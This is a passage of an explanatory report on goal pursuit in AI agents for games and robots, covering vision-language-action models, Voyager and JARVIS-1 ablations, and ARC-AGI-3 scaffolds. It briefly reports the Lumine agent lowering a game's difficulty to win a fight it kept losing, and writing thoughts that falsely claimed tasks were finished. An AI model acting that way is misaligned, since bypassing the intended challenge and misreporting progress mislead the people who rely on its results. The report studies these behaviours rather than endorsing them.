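Researchers could look for such preferences by starting the practised agent and the original SIMA 2 in ASKA with no instruction and comparing what they do. If only the practised agent began to gather materials and build, its weights would seem to encode some of the task setter's aim. If it waited for an instruction, the aim would still be in the prompt. An agent that gathered and built might just be repeating familiar actions, so researchers would then have to make the usual materials useless and see whether it still collected them.

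A developer could also leave the task setter connected after training. The combined system would then choose tasks, carry them out and improve at them without a person giving each instruction. The developer could still redirect the agent's future practice by changing the sentence that states its broad aim, but the agent would keep the skills it had already learned.

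## What changes when one network both plans and acts?

In JARVIS-1, the planner sends the controller a short sentence, so anyone can read the controller's current instruction. A vision-language-action model such as SIMA 2 does not have to produce one, and most of its processing between instruction and movement is in numbers rather than words. Robotics researchers, who use the same kind of model to control robot arms, have done most of the research on whether it follows instructions or repeats familiar motions.

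### Turning movements into tokens

A language model writes by choosing tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The simplest way to make it move something is to let some of the tokens stand for movements. RT-2 did this in 2023, and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) credits it with introducing vision-language-action models.

Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 5 cm to the left or right in one step. An engineer divides this range into ten bins of 1 cm and assigns each bin a token the model rarely uses. A recorded movement of 2.3 cm to the right falls into the eighth bin, so it becomes the eighth token. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict this token from the picture and the instruction, just as it predicts the next word of a sentence. When the robot is running, a program converts the predicted token to the midpoint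 of its bin, a movement of 2.5 cm to the right. The other directions and the gripper have their own tokens, so a full command is a short string of tokens.

The model has to learn what these tokens mean from scratch. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found that the vision-language model Gemma 3, before any robot training, gave much higher probabilities to movements written in ordinary language than to movements written in rarely used tokens. The game agent in *Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, therefore writes key presses as text. One of its commands, which covers a fifth of a second, sends the player to a treasure chest:

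| Text | Effect in the game |
|---|---|
| 92 0 0 | Turns the view 92 units to the right, with no vertical movement or scrolling |
| Shift W, three times | Dashes forward for 100 milliseconds |
| F W, twice | Keeps moving forward while pressing the key for interacting |
| F | Stops and tries to open the chest |

The π0 family of robot models uses a separate action module instead. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe π0.5 as an image encoder with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2.6 billion, and an "action expert" with 300 million. The action expert draws on the language model's internal activity and learns by a method called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded movement x_1 with random noise x_0:

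x_t = (1 − t) × x_0 + t × x_1

The action expert then learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. If the recorded movement is 4, the noise is −2 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 1 and the correct prediction is 6. To produce a new movement, the expert starts from noise and changes it in small steps, following its own predictions. This is faster than writing tokens one by one. With this design, the "single network" still has a planner-like part and a controller-like part, which exchange numbers instead of sentences.

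### Agents for Minecraft and Genshin Impact

In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed RT-2 by reassigning the 51 least-used tokens of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, 22 to the mouse and 29 to special keys. They first trained the model on 277,000 items of text about Minecraft, then added captions, questions about screenshots, and about 404,000 examples of locating objects. The model learned to imitate recorded play only after this training.

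The table gives average success rates on short Minecraft tasks. The researchers fine-tuned all three versions of Qwen2-VL on recordings of the test tasks.

| Model | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 54% | 38% | 57% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL, no earlier game training | 79% | 84% | 60% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL, trained first on other recorded play | 75% | 86% | 65% | 29% |
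| JARVIS-VLA | 88% | 95% | 77% | 70% |

JARVIS-VLA beat the version trained on more recorded play, despite having only 21% as much of it. Training on text and pictures therefore improved the model's actions, which is good evidence that what a network learns without acting can carry over into action. It is weaker evidence about planning, because much of the extra training was practice at recognising things on a Minecraft screen, and the tasks are single steps, such as smelting one item. STEVE-1 also managed 57% of these crafting tasks but none of those in the HiSTEVE tests, so success rates from different test sets are hard to compare.

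Lumine attempts much longer tasks. Its developers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to play Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, in real time from the screen. The main part of its training used 1,731 hours of recorded play, nearly all without instructions. The resulting model could pick things up, fight and follow roads, but it tended to continue whatever it was already doing, which the developers call "behavioral inertia". For example, it had trouble leaving for a specified place.

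The developers then trained it on 200 hours of play with instructions, taken from moments when the player switched from one activity to another. At these moments the picture alone doesn't show what the player will do next, so the model has to use the instructions to predict it. Success on simple tasks rose by 61% in relative terms, to more than 80% in each of four categories. After a fight, the model now looked around for the chest it had unlocked, while the earlier version usually walked on. The model had already learned the movements by imitation, and training with instructions made it better at choosing among them.

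### Writing a thought before acting

A model that reacts only to the last few seconds can easily lose track of a long task. On the way to a quest, Lumine would come across a puzzle or some enemies, deal with them, and then wander. To prevent this, people watched 15 hours of recordings and wrote about 15,000 first-person thoughts explaining the players' decisions. After training on these, Lumine could write its own thought before choosing which keys to press.

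The first prompt tells Lumine to complete the main storyline. Once Lumine writes a thought, that thought replaces the instruction and stays in the prompt until Lumine writes another. Its current goal is therefore a readable sentence that the network wrote and the scaffold preserves. The scaffold also forces a new thought after 100 steps (20 seconds) without one, which helps when the agent is stuck.

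The researchers divided the first hour of the story into five parts and tested each part three times. Lumine succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts before the reasoning stage and 14 of 15 after it. But the reasoning data came from recordings of this same part of the story, so the gain may partly reflect extra training on it. Turning off the thoughts in the finished model would be a cleaner test of whether they help.

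Reasoning delays an agent's next action. Lumine begins its next action after 114 milliseconds without a thought and after 234 with one, which is longer than the 200 milliseconds between the images it receives. The delay causes little trouble because thoughts are infrequent. In one complete run of 56 minutes, Lumine wrote 593 thoughts, or about one every six seconds. Experienced players took 53 minutes on average and new players 78. Hancock and colleagues' robot model takes much longer to reason and act. It writes out a subtask, a rough plan of motion and then the movement itself, and the median time for one cycle is 6.1 seconds. That is fast enough to handle a carrot on a table but too slow to respond to an enemy in a game.

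An agent's actions don't always match its written thoughts. Lumine sometimes pressed keys that contradicted the thought it had just written. Its developers found errors in 8.8% of the thoughts, mostly descriptions of things that weren't there or premature claims to have finished something.

Lumine also played games that were absent from its gameplay training, with mixed results. It finished the opening missions of Wuthering Waves, which came out after Qwen2-VL's training data ended, in 107 minutes, compared with 101 for new players. In Honkai: Star Rail, where characters cannot jump, it repeatedly tried to jump across gaps as it would in Genshin Impact. When it kept losing the final fight of a chapter, it lowered the game's difficulty and won, which looks like switching to another means to the same goal. These games also mark where to go next, so their designers had already done much of the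 planning.

### Instructions or familiar motions?

The most direct tests of instruction following use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Many models succeed in over 90% of them. But in *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects shifted by amounts too small to see, so a model could score well by memorising one motion for each scene.

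Zhou and colleagues made larger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, a model asked for the dressing grasped the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. The model also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Moving an object by more than 0.2 units reduced the success of two models, OpenVLA and π0, to zero, while π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

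The "xxx" test is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the instruction gives the robot nothing else to do. A clear request for a different object in the same scene is a better test. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects within reach. Success fell almost to zero, and the models usually still fetched the soup.

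Imitation learning can easily produce this behaviour. If the soup scene always comes with the soup instruction, a network can predict every recorded movement without using the words. Using them improves its predictions only where the same scene comes with different instructions. Grant and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers left the instruction blank in two groups of tasks, one in which the scene largely reveals the task and one in which it doesn't.

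| Model | Obvious task, full instruction | Obvious task, empty | Ambiguous task, full instruction | Ambiguous task, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |

The models do use language, but mainly when the picture alone doesn't determine the task, and they may not use it correctly. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did so anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

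Newer models handle altered scenes better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 across all LIBERO-Plus changes. *APT* (2026), which first trains the action module separately, reports 77.6% with reworded instructions and 80.1% with rearranged objects. Fei and colleagues had measured 61.0% and 70.4% for π0. But a reworded instruction still describes the same task, so a model that ignored language would also pass that part.

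Other researchers try to give the instructions more influence over the model's actions. *CounterAlign* (2026) adds counterfactual examples to the training of π0.5. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies a correction like STEVE-1's to robot models.

### Reading and altering the activity inside

Researchers can also look for the instruction inside the network. Wulff and Cangelosi ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with an altered instruction, replaced one layer's activity with its activity from a run with the original instruction, and measured how much the predicted movement changed. If replacing a layer's activity changes the predicted movement, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

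Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". Synonyms had little effect, as they should. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect, although it made the task impossible. The researchers compared every prediction with the original recorded movement, so their results show that reversing a direction changes the action, but they don't show that "right" sends the arm to the right.

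Grant and colleagues made a more drastic change by recording the activity in π0.5's action module during one task and inserting it while the robot was doing another. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. They repeated this with a real arm after moving the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been.

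They conclude that the model has learned motions tied to fixed coordinates, which is more than this experiment can show. The inserted activity came from two of the last layers of an 18-layer module, so inserting it was close to inserting the movement itself, including the object's old position. Without the insertion, the same arm went to the object's new position. The failures in Zhou and colleagues' tests are better evidence of memorised motions, because the model was running normally in those tests.

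In another experiment, Grant and colleagues gave five models an empty instruction and edited the activity in the vision-language part at the positions where the instruction would have been. Four of the five again chose the right task, which did not happen with random edits or edits taken from a different task. In these four models, then, activity in the vision-language part indicates which task to do, and the network uses it. Similarly, altering SmolVLA's action module made the arm reach for the wrong place, whereas altering its vision-language part mostly made the arm stall. The division between choosing a task and moving seems to reappear inside the network, though here "choosing" means picking one of a few dozen tasks from training.

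Flexible goal pursuit also requires choosing suitable means. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made familiar objects heavier in simulation and signalled the change in the instruction or the picture. When a 16.5 g mug became a 186.1 g mug full of coffee, π0.5 dropped it. Most of the six models tested lifted heavy and light objects in the same way, and the exceptions reacted to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. The original simulation gave every object the same low density, so the models had little opportunity to learn about weight there, but general knowledge about full mugs did not make up for this.

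### How training on actions erodes other abilities

Some of that knowledge may disappear during training. Xu found that information about an object's weight and fragility was harder to read from the networks' language activity after robot training than before. Fine-tuning on recordings of robot arms changes the network's weights to predict movements, but doesn't reward it for keeping other abilities, such as reading charts.

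Hancock and colleagues measured the damage with questions about images. The table gives scores out of 100 on MMMU, which covers academic subjects, and TextVQA, which involves reading text in photographs.

| Model | MMMU | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, before robot training | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA, built from Prismatic | 26.3 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, before robot training | 46.0 | 68.9 |
| VLM2VLA, built from Gemma 3 12B | 42.7 | 64.9 |
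| π0.5 | 24.0 | 10.0 |

The loss may be smaller than OpenVLA's score of zero suggests, since a model trained to output only action tokens could fail to write an answer even if it still has the information needed. Either way, it can no longer reason in words before it acts.

The usual remedy is to keep mixing other data into the training, as the SIMA Team did. About a fifth of the data in Lumine's first training stage was text and images from the web. This isn't always enough. π0.5 also had mixed training and still scores poorly. Engineers can instead freeze the vision-language model and train only the action module, but then the model can't adapt its perception to movement. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging the trained action model's weights with those of another model, which requires no further training.

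VLM2VLA, Hancock and colleagues' own model, describes movements in plain language, so the new data resembles what Gemma has already learned. This let the researchers use a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They also trained a version in the same way but with rarely used tokens for the movements. It answered questions about images nearly as well as VLM2VLA. But when a real robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts and the other version in 30%. The model therefore had to connect its knowledge to movement as well as keep it.

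### Why engineers still separate planning from movement

Separate planners are still used, even though one network can both plan and act. VLM2VLA itself relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide after each cycle whether to retry the current subtask or start the next. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a larger system that, like Gemini Robotics 1.5, has separate reasoning and action models. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans and tracks progress, and the action model can now control a whole humanoid body. Together they carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

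Separating the planner from the action model lets each run at its own speed. Hansen and Xu explain that ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. ER 2 calls the action model as a tool, so developers can replace that model with another, or with a person operating the robot remotely. The planner also keeps its general knowledge because it doesn't need to be fine-tuned on motor commands. Its judgment of progress is still limited. It sorted video frames into five levels of completion with 57.4% accuracy, though it found the exact moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy.

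A separate planner can also hide an action model's weakness with language. In the system described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the planner turns freely worded requests into instructions the action module can handle, so the module never receives unusual phrasing. To a user, the system may seem to understand almost any request, although the action module, which moves the arm, responds to only a narrow range of them. The module still has trouble when objects are in unfamiliar places.

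### Finding a goal when there is no part to remove

Switching off a layer is the nearest equivalent, in a single network, to replacing the planner, but it reveals little about goals. When Grant and colleagues set any one layer of X-VLA to zero, its success rate fell from about 95% to 0%. When they did the same to a layer of SmolVLA's action module, the model's success rate fell by only a few points on some groups of tasks. Neither result identifies where the goal is, because a layer may be essential for seeing or moving, and another layer may hold a copy of the same information.

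The evidence therefore has to come from changing the instructions and from studying the activity inside the network, preferably in the same experiment. Suppose a robot has been told to pick up a mug. A researcher moves a bowl from its usual place, then edits the activity that represents the task so that the bowl becomes the target. If the arm finds the bowl in its new place, the edit has changed a goal that the rest of the network can pursue with whatever movement the scene requires. The edit has only selected another memorised motion if the arm goes to the bowl's usual place.

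Lumine would be easier to test because it writes its current goal in words. A researcher could replace the thought "follow the quest marker" with "return to the village" halfway along a road and see whether the agent's key presses change to match. If the agent turned round and headed back to the village, the written goal would be controlling its actions. If it kept walking towards the marker, the written goal would be a poor guide to what the network was doing.

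## Which components account for performance when they are removed or swapped?

Voyager and JARVIS-1 have separate parts that pass text to one another. Their developers could therefore remove or replace one part and measure how much worse the agent performed. Other researchers have since kept the language model fixed and changed the scaffold around it.

### Removing parts of Voyager

Wang and colleagues changed one part of Voyager at a time and counted how many different items it discovered. They ran each method three times in their main comparison but don't separately report the number of runs for the ablations. Voyager's normal runs discovered 58 to 67 items, so chance is unlikely to explain drops as large as the ones below. The last column applies each drop to the normal average of 63 items.

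| Change | Drop in items discovered | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's choices | 93% | about 4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code instead of GPT-4 | 82% (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many) | about 11 |
| No critic | 73% | about 17 |

For the random tasks, the researchers listed 101 items that Voyager had obtained and drew each task from the list at random. If the first draw is a diamond sword, GPT-4 has four attempts to write a single program that gets from an empty inventory to the sword. In a normal run, Voyager would have worked up to the sword through easier tasks, each of which left it with a tool or a stored program. Both versions broadly aim to collect different items, so the drop shows how much Voyager depends on a sensible series of steps towards that aim.

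Wang and colleagues also tried a list of ten tasks written by people, from mining three logs to mining one diamond. Voyager found more items when GPT-4 chose the tasks, but the written list was bound to do badly on this measure because it gives the agent no reason to catch a fish or make green dye. Counting how often each version found a diamond would have been fairer.

Removing the critic also used up iterations. Voyager normally moves on as soon as the critic approves a program, which may be after one iteration. Without the critic, it rewrote every program three times, even if the first version had worked. Each task then took four iterations, so a run of 160 iterations could cover only 40 tasks. Some of the 73% drop probably comes from this repetition rather than from losing the critic's judgment and advice. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving the version without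 a critic enough extra iterations to attempt the usual number of tasks.

In the comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results. The comparison therefore measures how well the models write working programs, and it doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 would have chosen tasks.

The skill library mattered less early in the run. Without it, Voyager reached stone tools in 9 iterations instead of 11 and iron tools in 29 instead of 21, differences that are small compared with the variation between runs. Voyager reached diamond tools in only one of three runs with the library and in none without it. Wang and colleagues report that, without the library, the number of items levelled off later in the run, when stored programs should help most. In the transfer test, too, the library mostly saved time.

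The researchers never removed Mineflayer. Voyager would have scored zero without it, which would have been true but uninformative.

### Swapping JARVIS-1's language model and memory

The JARVIS-1 experiments seem to contradict Voyager's result about model strength. Wang, Cai and colleagues ran JARVIS-1 with four language models on a selection of tasks, testing each task in at least 20 worlds. ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model with extra training on Minecraft text did almost as well as GPT-4, but a larger Llama 2 model without that training did not.

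The researchers conclude that memory greatly improves a language model's planning, since ChatGPT could nearly match GPT-4 with the help of memory. But all four versions had a memory, so the researchers would also have had to compare ChatGPT and GPT-4 without one to find out whether memory closed the gap.

Each version had also practised for four rounds before the test, and JARVIS-1 saves only successful plans. A model that plans badly would have saved fewer plans to consult later. Replacing the language model may therefore have changed the memory as well, and some of Llama 2's low score could come from a poor collection of saved plans.

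The evidence for the memory itself is stronger. As the memory grew to 425 successful runs, JARVIS-1's success rate rose for every important item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Practice changes nothing else in JARVIS-1, so the improvement must come from the memory. How the scaffold searches the memory also matters. Results improved when GPT worked out the intermediate items before the search, and again when the search also took the current situation into account.

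Memory also saved time. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning to produce a workable plan, while DEPS, which has no memory, needed more than six. On a task with a time limit, fewer rounds leave more time for mining.

### Why a stronger model helped only one of them

The two papers tested language models on different tasks. Voyager's model must write working JavaScript. If it calls a function that does not exist, the program stops, even if the idea behind it was good. JARVIS-1's model only has to list the steps, which a model that programs poorly can still do well enough. Its prompt often includes a similar plan from memory, so it may need to change only a quantity or a tool.

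Voyager and JARVIS-1 are also scored differently. Voyager's score is a running total, so early failures limit later gains. An agent that can't write a program for smelting iron will also miss the bucket, the shears and the iron armour. JARVIS-1's tests measure a separate success rate for each task, so failing to make a bucket doesn't affect the score for a boat.

JARVIS-1's controller could also have hidden a difference between the models. Suppose GPT-4 plans a diamond task correctly 90% of the time and ChatGPT 70%, but the controller carries out a correct plan only 10% of the time. The success rates would then be 9% and 7%. If each model made 20 attempts, GPT-4 would succeed about twice and ChatGPT about once, a difference too small to show which model plans better. The SIMA Team's tests of Gemini without gameplay training have the same problem.

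Task order also had a much smaller effect on JARVIS-1 than on Voyager. JARVIS-1 did worse when it practised tasks in random order than in GPT's order, but its performance did not collapse as Voyager's did. Voyager divides a long project into steps mostly through the prompt that proposes tasks. JARVIS-1's planner divides every task it receives into steps, so it can still split up a hard task that arrives too early.

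### The controller on diamond tasks

Wang, Cai and colleagues observed that JARVIS-1's controller, STEVE-1, was often the bottleneck on diamond tasks because it could not reliably carry out short instructions. They did not test this by replacing STEVE-1, but their figures for DEPS suggest how much a controller can limit success. DEPS produced a correct plan for getting diamonds in just under half of attempts but found diamonds in about 0.59%. If only correct plans can succeed, the agent successfully carried out slightly more than 1% of its correct plans.

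The controller could produce this result even if it usually succeeded at each step. A diamond takes at least 13 subgoals. If each succeeded 71% of the time, all 13 would succeed in about 1.2% of attempts (0.71^13).

Perfect plans would have raised DEPS's success rate only from about 0.6% to 1.2%, while perfect control would have raised it to nearly 50%, about what DEPS achieved in the text version of Minecraft. ROCKET-1 later reached 25% with a different controller, but it also had a different planner, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the controller.

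### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has given some of the clearest recent evidence about scaffolds. The model chooses one action at a time without being told the rules or what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

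OpenAI's researchers made two changes to the scaffold. They kept the model's private reasoning, and they had the model summarise the history when it became too long (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The researchers give one score for the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

ARC Prize has since tested newer models in both kinds of scaffold. In its standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted scaffold uses the provider's own methods for keeping hidden reasoning and shortening the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores for six settings that control how much the model reasons:

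| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changes scores by up to 45 points in the standard scaffold but only about 3 in the adapted one, so how important long reasoning appears depends on which scaffold is tested. The effect is smaller in the adapted scaffold partly because scores there are already close to 100% and have little room to rise. The adapted scaffold also lets the model keep what it has already worked out, which leaves less to work out on each turn.

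The gap remained in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% in the adapted one, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The ranking of models can also change. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard scaffold, with around 80%, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

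People disagree about how to interpret these scores. ARC Prize told The Decoder that a standard scaffold without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI's researchers reply that scores from such a scaffold reflect its settings as well as the model. The scaffold alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, despite The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features. The two scores come from different sets of games, but the difference is too large to ignore. GPT-6 Astra's best score depended on both the adapted scaffold and the model's own ability.

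Unlike Voyager's scaffold, the adapted scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 contains no information about the games and supplies no overall goal. The model has to infer the goal from what happens on the screen, and the scaffold helps it keep that goal and its plan from one action to the next.

People can read some of what the model keeps in the standard scaffold. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, which controls moved them, and the order in which it planned to use them. The adapted scaffold also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, which makes the agent more capable but its current plan harder to inspect.

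### When extra scaffolding adds little

Bigger scaffolds don't always help. One prize-winning entry in an earlier round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition had a lot of machinery around the language model GPT-OSS-120B, but according to ARC Prize, the entry's best run had all of it switched off.

The Strands Agents developers, who make an open-source toolkit for building agents, report a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in their own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. They were testing their own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

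A strong model can also build part of the scaffold itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a pathfinding program, then added programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare those predictions with what happened. In Voyager, people had written the pathfinding and combat functions. If deleting GPT-6 Astra's pathfinding program lowered the score, the program would seem essential, but the model might write it again.

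Pokémon games, which take many hours to finish, are another common test of scaffolds. A thick scaffold might read the player's position from the game's memory, keep a map and calculate routes, while a thin one gives the model little more than the screen and the buttons. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only visual input, and Strands Agents reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the same game from screenshots. Neither model therefore needed a program to read the map for it.

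Finishing the game once doesn't show how much a thicker scaffold would have helped, because that scaffold might have prevented hundreds of wrong turns without changing the final result. To measure the difference, researchers could run the same model with each scaffold and count the actions it takes to reach each gym, the buildings where players fight the game's main opponents.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished FireRed but scored very badly on the small puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. One likely reason is that guides to FireRed are all over the internet, while the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game exist only in the game. FireRed also records the player's progress, so a player who has forgotten the last hour can open a menu and see which badges and Pokémon they have. ARC-AGI-3 games have no such menu, so an agent loses more when the scaffold discards its reasoning. Familiarity does not fully explain the model's success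 in commercial games, since it also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

### What removing a part cannot show

Suppose an agent has a planner that produces a correct plan 50% of the time and a controller that completes each subgoal 90% of the time. For a task with ten subgoals, the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.9^10 = 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.17

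or about 17%. If researchers remove the planner, the agent has no subgoals to carry out and success falls to zero. If they remove the controller, the agent can't move and success also falls to zero. Each part seems to account for all of the agent's performance.

Voyager's drops of 93%, 82% and 73% add up to 248%, so they can't be shares of its performance. Each one shows only how much worse Voyager does without that part when everything else stays the same.

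Removing a part also doesn't show which part is worth improving. In the table below, agent A is the one just described, and agent B has a worse planner and a better controller.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is correct | 50% | 20% |
| Each subgoal succeeds | 90% | 99% |
| Whole task succeeds | 17% | 18% |
| Success with a perfect planner | 35% | 90% |
| Success with a perfect controller | 50% | 20% |
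| Success without either part | 0% | 0% |

The two agents succeed almost equally often, and removing either part reduces both agents' success to zero. But a better controller would help agent A more than agent B, which would gain almost nothing. Researchers can detect this difference only by replacing a part with a better one, as the text version of Minecraft in effect did for DEPS.

All these experiments measure success, which is a more serious limitation for the question of goals. An agent will almost never make a diamond pickaxe if someone deletes the word "diamond" from the planner's prompt, and it won't make one if someone disconnects the attack button. The agent has lost its goal in the first case and still has it but can't reach it in the second, yet the success rate is zero or close to it in both. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness tries to correct for missing skills,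 but an ordinary ablation does not.

### Crossing planners with controllers

A better experiment would test every combination of several planners and several controllers on the same tasks. It would also change the goal partway through and measure whether the agent starts doing something that suits the new goal, even if it does it badly, and whether it finishes.

Suppose an agent is looking for iron when the user asks for a bed instead. An agent that turns back to look for sheep has changed its goal, even if every sheep escapes. With invented numbers, the results for two planners and two controllers might be:

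| Combination | Turns to the new goal | Finishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 1, controller 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Planner 1, controller 2 | 88% | 70% |
| Planner 2, controller 1 | 40% | 8% |
| Planner 2, controller 2 | 42% | 33% |

Here, the planner determines how often the agent switches to the new goal, and changing the controller makes almost no difference. Once the agent has switched, it reaches the goal about 20% of the time with controller 1 and 80% with controller 2, whichever planner it has. This would be good evidence that the planner is responsible for changing goals and the controller for reaching them.

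The results could also be less clear if the controller doesn't reliably follow the planner. STEVE-1 tended to ignore instructions until its developers strengthened the instructions' effect. With a controller like that, the agent might keep looking for iron even after the planner sent the right instruction. The rate at which the agent switched to the new goal would then depend on the controller too, and part of the agent's goal pursuit would reside there. Researchers should therefore record the planner's instructions as well as the agent's movements.

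They would also have to vary the scaffold, because GPT-6 Astra's results show that the effect of one component can depend heavily on another. In an experiment with only one scaffold, a planner could look weak because the scaffold discarded its plans.

Such an experiment would take a lot of play time. The JARVIS-1 evaluation covered about 200 tasks, most of them attempted at least 30 times. At that scale, testing all 16 combinations of four planners and four controllers would require around 96,000 attempts, or 16,000 hours of play at ten minutes each, without varying the scaffold. A few dozen well-chosen tasks would be more realistic.

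Swap results also depend on how well the planner and controller work together. STEVE-1 is so sensitive to wording that a planner with prompts suited to it could seem worse with another controller just because of the wording. Researchers could reduce this problem by adjusting the wording for each planner and controller pair on separate practice tasks. They can't swap parts this way in a single network such as SIMA 2, but they can change its instruction halfway through a task and record separately whether it switches to the new goal and whether it achieves it.

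## Does training or the design of the deployed system produce the goal pursuit?

Swapping planners and controllers can show which part an agent's goal pursuit depends on, but not how that part became capable of it. GPT-4 could split a Minecraft task into steps because of its training, but it did nothing in Minecraft until someone wrote Voyager's prompts and loop. People who accept both facts can still disagree about what explains the agent's goal pursuit. Some credit the design of the deployed system, some credit training, and others hold that only the whole system has a goal.

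### Goals supplied by the prompt and the loop

A language model that has only been through pretraining, called a base model, gives a probability to each possible next word:

P(w_{n+1} | w_1, …, w_n)

Here, w_1 to w_n are the words so far. A program uses these probabilities to pick the next word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Suppose the text is "The player needs wool, so the next step is to find a". The most likely next word might be "sheep". If someone changes "wool" to "milk", it might become "cow". The network is the same in both cases, and the goal is a word that a person typed.

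*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that people should describe a chatbot as playing a role. The prompt introduces a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. The character can appear to have goals, but according to the paper, the model and the program running it have none, "not even simulated versions".

Shanahan and colleagues compare how a person and a chatbot play twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks with it, while a chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object. They add that a hidden note with the object's name would easily fix this. Voyager's scaffold works like such a note because it writes the overall goal into the task-proposing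 prompt in every cycle.

The essay *Simulators*, which Shanahan and colleagues cite, compares a predictive model to a law of physics. The same law governs a rolling rock and an animal looking for food, but has no goal of its own. A good enough predictor can simulate characters with any goal. The essay also gives a reason to expect that the model won't protect those characters' goals. During pretraining, the model predicts text that already exists. Its output never affects what it receives next, so training gives it no direct incentive to control its prompt.

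*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI systems in general. Evolution kept organisms that survived and reproduced, while developers adjust a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks. Drexler argues that this training produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system uses its abilities when someone gives it a task or a role. On this view, even reinforcement learning can teach a system to win a game without giving it a desire to play. Drexler had already described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute.

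The early agents fit well with the view that the deployed system's design produces the goal pursuit. In SayCan, the language model only rated skills, and a program chose among them. Someone could change Voyager's goal by editing one prompt.

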